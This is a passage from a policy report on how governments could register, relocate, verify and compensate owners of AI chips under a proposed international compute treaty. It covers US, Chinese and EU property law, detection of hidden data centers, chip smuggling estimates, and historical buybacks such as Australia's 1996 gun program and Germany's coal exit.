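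Under these cases, the government might owe owners nothing if it orders them to destroy chips on their own premises, but an order to deliver the same chips undamaged to a government warehouse would almost certainly be a taking. Relocation falls in between if owners keep title and can use the chips over a network but must house them in someone else's building. Horne suggests that losing physical control matters more than keeping a financial interest. Congress would improve its legal position by letting owners choose between moving the chips to any licensed commercial data center, selling them to a licensed buyer, exporting them to another member state, or destroying them.

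The government would also argue that chips are dangerous. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had let regulators require pesticide makers to disclose trade secrets in exchange for permission to sell their products. In Horne, it refused to apply that reasoning to raisins, which it called a healthy snack. Chips are harmless in themselves, so the comparison with pesticides would depend on whether judges accepted the treaty's view of the danger in what people could build with them.

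### What a president could do without Congress

In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Congress had not authorized the seizure, and the Court held that neither the war nor the president's role as commander in chief could replace that authority. Under Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have followed, presidential power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

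Truman had some statutory powers to take property, including one in the Defense Production Act, but government lawyers called that power too cumbersome for the crisis. A president today would have fewer powers to take property, because Congress let that part of the Act lapse in 1953. The Act still lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate materials and facilities, and forbid hoarding of scarce goods. In April 2020 the health department used it to obtain about 192,000 masks that the FBI had found in a hoarder's stock, and paid the owner the pre-pandemic price. But a company that runs its chips all day isn't hoarding them, and presidents have generally used the Act to increase supplies. A court would probably be skeptical if a president used it to shut down a whole industry's equipment.

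Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president may block the use or transfer of property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Courts have usually held that such a freeze is not a taking because the owner keeps the title. However, the power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. The president may confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and then only from foreigners involved in them. The president could therefore use the Act to freeze a Chinese company's servers in Virginia, but it would be a poor basis for ordering every American owner to hand over or move their chips.

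### The gold order of 1933

President Roosevelt gave such an order to every American owner of gold in 1933. Executive Order 6102, issued on April 5, gave people until May 1 to deliver their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to a bank, which paid them $20.67 an ounce in ordinary money. People could each keep $100 worth (a little under five ounces), rare coins, and gold they needed for their trade, such as jewelry or dentistry. The order also exempted gold held for foreign governments. Anyone who willfully disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

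Compliance was partial. By May 10 the government had received about $300 million in gold coins and $470 million in gold certificates. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz put the coins still missing from official counts in January 1934 at $287 million, and suspected that people had illegally kept most of them. If so, about half the coins were never handed in. Racks of chips would be much harder to hide than coins, and most of their owners are companies with accounts and electricity bills. But people could hand in gold at any bank, while nobody has built the sites where owners would have to deliver their chips.

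The courts let the gold surrender program continue, but a federal judge found the original order invalid. Frederick Campbell, a New York lawyer, had 27 gold bars at Chase National Bank and sued when the bank would not return them. The judge ruled that the surrender demand was invalid because Roosevelt had signed the order, while the statute gave that power to the Treasury secretary. The Treasury then issued a new order. In January 1934 the government raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce, so everyone who had surrendered their gold missed a large gain. Nortz, who had surrendered $106,300 in gold certificates, sued for the difference. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, reasoning that even if the government had paid him in gold coins, he would have had to surrender them at the old price.

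The gold order relied on a 1917 wartime trade law that Congress had extended to peacetime emergencies a month earlier. In 1977 Congress limited that law to wartime again and replaced its peacetime powers with the narrower emergency powers act. A president who wanted to do the same with chips would therefore need a new statute.

### What new legislation would have to add

The statute would have to name the official who gives the orders, set the threshold and the deadline, and create the licenses that admit inspectors. It would also need to authorize relocation and destruction explicitly, because courts now expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates powers of great economic importance. The Supreme Court showed similar caution in Bond v. United States (2014), when it refused to apply the 1998 Act to a woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle, because Congress had not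 clearly said that the Act covered local crimes. Courts could likewise refuse to apply a chip statute to small owners if it does not clearly cover them.

The MIRI agreement's technical body probably could not lower the limit of 16 H100-equivalents for American owners by itself. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, the treaty's members made further decisions under it. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that those decisions were not binding law in the United States, partly because treating them as binding might hand American lawmaking to an international body. So Congress would have to let an American agency adopt each new limit, under standards written into the statute.

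The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the most ambitious American bill so far, but its main powers concern AI systems rather than chips. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's threshold for a ban. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would have to submit plans to the department in advance and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

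*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists no duty to register, move or surrender existing chips. The new agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which most naturally means deleting a model and would leave the servers intact. The nearest thing to a hardware measure is a policy of using export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", but the summary does not specify who would receive a dissolved company's chips. During the pause, owners could apparently keep their data centers and use them for smaller models.

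The bill could still affect hardware indirectly. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes a clause that forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said today's models can already do that. If a court agreed, companies would have to delete their best models, and many chips would be used much less. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

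Sanders had introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes safety legislation. That would slow growth in the number of chips but would not affect those already in use. Neither measure would give an American government the powers that a treaty like MIRI's requires, although a charter system could become the license that inspections depend on.

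### China

Chinese law separates expropriation, in which the state acquires property permanently, from requisition, in which it uses property temporarily. Article 13 of the constitution permits both in the public interest, according to law and with compensation. Article 117 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies this rule to movable property and requires the compensation to be fair and reasonable. But the Code's detailed article on expropriation, Article 243, covers only land and buildings. Article 245 allows the state to requisition movable property in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics, and requires it to return the property after use.

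China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 goes further by letting the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilization, if the state's own reserves are not enough. Every organization must comply. The law exempts household necessities and homes, and the authorities must return the property afterward and pay for damage and direct losses. Mobilization requires a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security, so the law would be a poor fit for carrying out a treaty with the United States.

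None of these provisions clearly covers a permanent order to move or destroy chips. China's law on legislation reserves the expropriation of non-state property for national statutes, so a ministry could not formally authorize such an order by decree. But the standing committee could quickly pass a statute authorizing it, and Chinese courts do not strike down statutes. The statute would also have to protect foreign inspectors from the counterespionage law, which since 2023 has covered data and documents related to national security.

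In practice, the Chinese government often does not need as much formal authority. In 2021, officials shut down cryptocurrency mining, which also runs on specialized chips, mainly through notices and pressure on local governments and power suppliers. The University of Cambridge estimates that China's share of worldwide Bitcoin mining fell to about zero that July and returned to more than a fifth by September, apparently because miners had hidden their activity. The ban was evidently limited by this concealment rather than by a lack of legal power.

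### The European Union and foreign owners

The European Union would depend mainly on its member states to take or relocate chips. Article 17 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights allows authorities to take people's possessions only in the public interest, under conditions set by law and with fair compensation in good time. They may regulate the use of property more freely. National constitutions can add requirements. Germany's, for example, requires any law that authorizes expropriation to specify the type and extent of compensation. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission demand information and require chipmakers to prioritize certain orders during a declared shortage, but does not let it seize finished chips.

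Foreign companies may also have a remedy under investment treaties, many of which let an investor from one country take the government of another to international arbitration. The treaties typically allow expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and with prompt compensation. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other, so a Chinese company with chips in Virginia, or an American one with chips in Shanghai, would have to rely on local law. A subsidiary in a third country might bring the claim instead, although tribunals have dismissed cases in which a company reorganized itself once it could foresee the dispute.

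Like American courts, tribunals tend to distinguish between taking property and regulating it. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim that Uruguay had expropriated its trademarks by restricting cigarette packaging, because the rules were a genuine health measure. Many treaties also make exceptions for essential security, but these may cover only part of what a government did. When India canceled a company's lease of satellite frequencies, another tribunal accepted the security defense for the 60 percent of the frequencies that India had reserved for military needs and rejected it for the rest. A government that confiscated chips and then used them for its own projects would have trouble with either defense.

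Investment treaties would matter most for plans that send chips abroad. Plan A would host chips in Mongolia and Canada. The United States has an investment treaty with Mongolia, and China has one with Canada. An American company could therefore bring a claim against Mongolia if Mongolia seized its chips. If China destroyed the chips, the company would have no treaty claim against China and could at most accuse Mongolia of failing to protect its property. States that joined such a plan could agree to bar these claims between themselves, but they could not cancel the rights of investors from countries that stayed out.

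## Finding and registering the chips that already exist

A government that can require owners to declare their chips still needs a rough estimate of how many there are to tell whether owners have left any out. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from chipmakers' revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports.

### The stock and its owners

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had delivered AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten write of 20.2 million "chips", but the number matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents, which can differ widely from the number of physical chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, which equal 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The roughly 148,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in February and March 2022 equal only 47,000 H100s, by Epoch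 AI's estimate. A register has to record both the number of chips and their H100-equivalents, because inspectors count chips while the treaty limits computing power.

The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI found that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Chipmakers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, two-thirds of them Nvidia's, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If shipments kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, 2026 would add about 33 million, which gives nearly the same total.

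Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Another 1.1 million belonged to Chinese companies, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

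The buildings are harder to find. Epoch AI had identified sites holding only about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large data centers that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with legal powers would do much better.

All of these figures are rough. For most types of chip in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90 percent range is about twice the bottom, and the totals leave out smaller chipmakers. In March 2026, after Amazon published sales figures, Epoch AI cut its count of one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A month later, Epoch AI found that a bookkeeping error had added about a million H100-equivalents to the total for "other" owners.

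### Declarations and sales records

Registration would start with the owners. Under Article V of the MIRI agreement, each state's register must list the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States must update their registers at least every 90 days.

Whoever holds the hardware has to declare it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, so their cloud suppliers would make most of the declarations. Server makers and dealers would have to declare too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million would have been in factories, warehouses, trucks and unfinished data halls.

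Authorities would then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors. These records become less reliable with every resale. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise says that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can divert it at each step. Some buyers also lie about who they are. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so TSMC's records would presumably name the wrong customer. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that American exporters and owners notify the government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. A few years of these notifications would leave a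 treaty inspectorate with much less to reconstruct.

Foreign inspectors could spot-check samples of the sales data rather than read all of it, as Scher and colleagues suggest. For example, they could pick serial numbers at random from a chipmaker's shipping list and ask to see those chips. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, 300 picks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 0.1 percent were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 picks for the same chance. Even 0.1 percent of the present stock is about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

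Errors in the list would make such a check less reliable. The United States might not trust Huawei's list, and China might not trust Nvidia's. Inspectors could compare both lists with sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and only three companies make in quantity.

### What each source finds at each size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each source would be to a state searching its own territory. In the table, "high" means very useful and "some" means useful but not reliable. Sizes are in H100-equivalents.

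| Source | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declaration | high | high | high | high |
| Sales records | high | high | high | some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | high | high | high | high |
| Inspections | high | high | high | high |
| Satellite and aerial images | high | high | some | – |
| Electricity monitoring | some | some | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | some | some | some | some |
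| Black-market monitoring | – | – | some | high |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | high |
| Location-tracking firmware | – | – | – | some |

The ratings are judgments, most of them untested. The methods in the top rows are also less reassuring than they look. Declarations reveal only the chips that owners honestly report, and inspectors can confirm a site only after another source has pointed them to it. Interviews would cover people essential to a data center, such as cooling technicians, hardware vendors and builders, but a small site needs few of them.

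For foreign inspectors, the rating for whistleblowers rises to very useful at every size, because they can report what a government is hiding. Interviews become less reliable, and stings are ruled out because they would violate the host country's sovereignty.

### How small a site can satellites see?

Cooling equipment can reveal a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters but would normally have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out.

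Operators can cool 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits, with all its equipment, into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The best test of this comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, and a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. How useful a nationwide search would be also depends on how many ordinary buildings the program flags by mistake, which a detection rate does not measure. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and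 that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

AI data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records. A utility can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the American government has identified 137 such mines. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of American businesses.

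All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. An operator trying to hide one could generate power on the premises and keep the training network off the internet. A state could put the chips inside an existing factory, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors into every aluminum smelter. Seismic sensors might pick up the fans and compressors of an underground site, but the sensors would have to be nearby, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

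Because of these limits, satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the MIRI agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

### The registration timetable

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first. The last column of the table shows how long clusters of each size need to reach 10^24 FLOP, under their assumptions.

| Deadline | Clusters registered by then (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach a banned run |
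|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | more than 10,000 | up to 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.2 to 12 days |
| Day 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 12 to 117 days |
| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | 117 days to 2 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest clusters in its row could finish a banned run. Larger clusters could finish well before the deadline. For example, a cluster of just under 1,000 H100-equivalents that stayed hidden until day 100 could complete eight such runs one after another.

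Scher and colleagues nevertheless expect states to register most chips early, because a few big sites hold most of them. They base this on a curve fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues. A dataset of known systems may understate the share of chips in small or secret ones, particularly in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

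The timetable conflicts with Article V's 120-day deadline for every covered cluster. Owners should report them all by day 100, but authorities have two years to find unreported clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A state that followed the timetable exactly could therefore be in breach of Article V for about 20 months. The simplest fix would be to make 120 days the deadline for declarations and give states two years to search for owners who did not declare. Moving the hardware may also need a later deadline, since the timetable has small clusters still being moved at day 100.

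Day 1 is also optimistic. According to the commentary on Article V, locating the large data centers would take days or weeks. It also suggests a slower schedule that gives states 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and 30 more for those above 10,000. One day is realistic only if governments have already located the data centers, and Scher and colleagues do want them to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. But a long preparation also gives a state time to hide chips before it signs, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks outside the area covered by a 1990 treaty.

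### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers there. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, probably from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 and a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were recent, fast models, so the median estimate of their computing power is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about 3 percent of the world's stock at the time and a third of China's.

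Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, and scaled up for undetected smuggling. The researchers guessed that 25 percent had been detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by what each one sells in a year, which gave 700,000 H100-equivalents.

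Two earlier estimates are similar. CNAS put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for both years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Two cases also account for more than 80 percent of the chips on Epoch AI's list. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China.

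A treaty might get many of these chips declared. Selling them is legal inside China, so their owners have little to fear from their own government if it orders them to declare. But American investigators would be able to trace the suppliers from the serial numbers, so suppliers could press owners to stay silent. To prevent this, Washington might have to promise not to use the register for old smuggling cases.

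### What location checks add

Several members of the U.S. Congress want exported chips to report their location. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods of locating chips by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping" checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation were not secure enough.

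In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied its secret key. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

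The three researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They still want inspectors to follow up leads from the pings, and they warn that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. They also recommend that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after a resale. A treaty register would also need a single body to do this.

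Pings would be less useful for a treaty than for export controls. They can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but not whether it is in a monitored facility or a warehouse across the street. Between inspections, they could cheaply confirm that registered chips have not moved far. They would not find a chip whose owner never installed the software or never connected the chip to an outside network. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the software with security updates that owners want, which might get companies and individuals to install it, but not a government hiding its own project.

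### Matching the register against production

Once the declarations are in, the inspectorate can calculate how many chips are missing by subtracting the chips scrapped and declared from the total produced. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 are good enough for a trial calculation, if all chips traced to a named company or to China count as declared.

The number of scrapped chips has to be estimated. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. If the stock tripled every year, chips sold before 2023 made up one twenty-seventh of it, or about 0.75 million H100-equivalents. Owners would have scrapped nearly all of these if chips last three years and hardly any if they last six, so a fair guess is 0.4 million scrapped, give or take 0.4 million. For production, a 10 percent margin of error is probably too small, since one bookkeeping mistake alone moved the total by 5 percent.

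| | Million H100-equivalents | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 | ± 2.0 |
| Minus scrapped | 0.4 | ± 0.4 |
| Minus declared | 16.8 | assumed exact |
| Unexplained | 3.0 | ± 2.0 |

The errors are independent, so the combined error is the square root of 2.0² + 0.4², or about 2.0. Between 1 and 5 million H100-equivalents would be unexplained. Universities and small cloud companies own many of these and would presumably declare them when asked. Smuggled chips might account for another 0.3 to 1.6 million.

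An inspectorate with the chipmakers' own shipping records would have a more accurate estimate. If those records were accurate to 1 percent, the combined error would fall to about 0.45 million H100-equivalents, mostly from uncertainty about scrap. So even if every owner had declared everything, the totals could not rule out 45 hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. For the stock at the end of 2026, the 1 percent error in production alone would be half a million. An error of that size would matter even more after deep cuts, when hidden chips would be a larger share of those left.

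The inspectorate can resolve this by matching individual chips by serial number instead of comparing totals. It then has a list of missing chips and the last known buyer of each, whom investigators can question. That leaves the chips that owners claim, without proof, to have thrown away before the treaty. Article V stops that category from growing by requiring a certificate for every later disposal. Most of the older missing chips would wear out within about six years if someone were running them, but they could last much longer if left in their boxes.

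## Paying the owners and counting the cost

Once a register shows who owns which chips, a government can estimate what consolidation would cost the owners. Owners who move chips pay for labor and freight and lose some weeks of use. If chips are switched off or restricted, their owners lose the income they would have earned from them. If chips are destroyed, their owners lose the chips' full remaining value. These losses differ so much in size that the total cost depends mainly on how many chips a treaty moves, idles or destroys.

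### What the chips are worth

If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about 52 million H100-equivalents will exist at the end of 2026. An H100 sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), but newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar, so total spending gives a better average. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers this year, most of it on computing equipment. If equipment accounts for 70 percent of that and chipmakers ship about 33 million H100-equivalents, each costs about $21,000, including its share of servers and network gear.

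The table rounds this to $20,000. It assumes that chips lose value evenly until they are worth nothing after three or six years, the ends of the range Epoch AI gives for a chip's typical life.

| Year of sale | H100-equivalents (millions) | Cost new ($ billions) | Value left, three-year life | Value left, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32.0 | 640 | 533 | 587 |
| 2025 | 12.3 | 246 | 123 | 185 |
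| 2024 | 4.7 | 94 | 16 | 55 |
| 2023 and earlier | 3.0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 52.0 | 1,040 | 672 | 847 |

Destroying every AI chip would therefore cost owners roughly $670 billion if chips last three years and $850 billion if they last six. The second figure is only about a quarter higher because most of the stock is less than a year old. The assumed lifespan would matter much more if governments waited two years. With no new chips added, the stock would then be worth about $110 billion on a three-year life and $500 billion on a six-year life.

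Rents suggest that three years is too short. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, an H100 rented out all year brings in $24,000 before expenses, even if its owner bought it in 2023. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older chips useful for longer than accountants assume. Ornn sells data on chip prices, but the rents support its argument.

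Those rents reflect a shortage. Under a treaty, a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips, while a cap on production would reduce supply, so prices could rise or fall. A compensation law would need to set a valuation date, preferably one before the negotiations became public.

### Idle chips and moved chips

Renting the whole stock of 52 million H100-equivalents for a year at $24,000 each would cost about $1.25 trillion. This far overstates the loss from idling the chips, because rents also cover electricity, buildings and staff, and there would not be enough customers for that many chips at that price. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model puts the cost of opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late at more than $500 million over the site's life. A site of that size holds about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the delay costs about $5,000 for each, or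 $260 billion for the whole stock. Shutting down a working site probably costs more than opening one late, since the owner has already paid for the chips and they keep aging while idle.

The MIRI agreement would idle only some of the chips, because people could keep running today's models. The effect would vary a lot between companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Much of that research would be illegal under the agreement. Cloud companies with a broader mix of customers would lose less. If half the world's chips were idle, the loss would be $130 billion a year by the lower estimate.

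Moving chips is cheap by comparison. If a tenth of the stock has to move, and dismantling, freight and reinstallation cost $1,000 per H100-equivalent, the work would cost about $5 billion. If those chips are off for two months, the lost use would cost about another $4 billion. New buildings to house the chips would be extra.

### Buildings, contracts and debts

If equipment is 70 percent of a data center's capital cost, the buildings, cooling and power connections for the present stock cost about $450 billion. These last much longer than chips, and owners would lose most of their value only if nobody else wanted the sites. Some buyers would want the grid connections, which are scarce. Owners would find it harder to get out of long power contracts. Microsoft, for example, signed a 20-year agreement in 2024 to buy the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island.

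AI developers have also promised to pay for capacity that does not exist yet. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's filing of November 2 disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 30, and some payments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

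Anthropic could escape some of these commitments, because about $213.8 billion of the earlier total is conditional or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

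Under these terms, who bears the loss would depend on the form of the treaty. If officials destroyed the servers, cloud companies could not deliver, and developers could probably stop paying. If the treaty only limited what the servers may do, cloud companies could still deliver, and a developer might have to pay for capacity it could no longer use for training. American courts only rarely excuse a buyer because the whole purpose of a contract has disappeared. Developers could not easily pass the loss on to their customers, many of whom, in Anthropic's case, can leave with little or no notice.

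Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, writes that CoreWeave and similar cloud companies have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the expectation of rapidly growing demand. These companies would be in more danger than Amazon or Google, which have other businesses to cover a loss. Where chips are the collateral for a loan, destroying them would leave the lender with little to recover if the borrower failed. Chipmakers, whose sales are currently worth several hundred billion dollars a year, would lose future sales, and governments don't usually compensate companies for sales they never made.

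Adding all these sums together would count some assets twice, because Anthropic's commitments are largely future rent on chips that other companies own or will buy. Much of the $900.9 billion also pays for things nobody has built yet. If construction stops early enough, society saves most of that money, although builders and suppliers would still claim cancellation costs.

### The payment options in the MIRI agreement

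Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to pay owners and think such programs could achieve much of the consolidation within each country. Governments could buy chips and put them in monitored facilities, or owners could keep their chips there and use them remotely. Cheaper electricity could encourage owners to take part. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

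Buying chips outright gives owners the strongest reason to come forward, but it also rewards speculators who buy chips to sell to the government. If fear of a treaty pushed the market price down to $12,000 while the government was expected to pay $20,000, a speculator would make $8,000 on each H100-equivalent. Chipmakers would also have a strong reason to keep producing, and at the 2026 rate of shipments, each month before a cutoff date would add about $55 billion to the government's bill. A government could limit this by announcing early that it will pay only for chips delivered before a certain date, and by checking serial numbers against invoices. It should also base the price on computing power, since a flat price per chip would overpay owners of old, slow chips.

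Letting owners keep their chips costs the government much less, and owners keep earning from permitted work. They also bear the risk that the rules become stricter later, so the largest owners would have a continuing reason to lobby for looser limits. This option suits a bank or university that runs existing models but offers little to a developer whose chips mainly train new ones.

Cheap electricity is a weak incentive. An H100-equivalent uses about one kilowatt including cooling, which costs $700 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even free power would be worth only about 3 percent of what an H100 earns in rent, and it would be worth nothing to owners who switched their chips off.

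The price for broken chips has to fall within a fairly narrow range. If it is too low, owners will keep them or sell them to repair shops. If it is close to the price of a working chip, people may damage old hardware to collect the money, or import broken chips from countries outside the agreement. Paying only for chips whose serial numbers are already on the national register would remove most of the incentive to import.

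### Guns in Australia and coal in Germany

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban pump-action shotguns and most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to buy those that people already owned. They based prices on March market values, from before the massacre. In about a year owners handed in some 640,000 guns and received about A$320 million, or about A$500 per gun. A temporary income tax surcharge of 0.2 percentage points paid for the buyback.

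Most estimates put this at around a fifth of all guns in the country. What share of the banned guns it represented is much less certain, because several states had never registered rifles and shotguns. Large crowds protested against the ban itself, but ordinary owners had little to negotiate because payments followed a published price list.

Germany's 2020 coal exit law set compensation in two ways. The government negotiated with the owners of lignite (brown coal) plants, promising €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, and both companies gave up their right to sue. For hard coal, it held auctions in which owners named the payment they would accept for closing. The maximum bid started at €165,000 per megawatt and fell in later rounds, and owners who held out risked being ordered to close without compensation.

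The first auction paid for the closure of about 4,800 megawatts at €317 million, an average of €66,000 per megawatt, or 40 percent of the maximum price. Vattenfall even entered its Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015. Some later auctions attracted too few bids to meet their targets. The payments negotiated with the two lignite companies led to a longer dispute, because the European Commission doubted that companies should receive so much for profits they expected far in the future. It approved RWE's payment only in December 2023. Coal regions were to receive up to €40 billion in public aid, about nine times the payments to the two companies.

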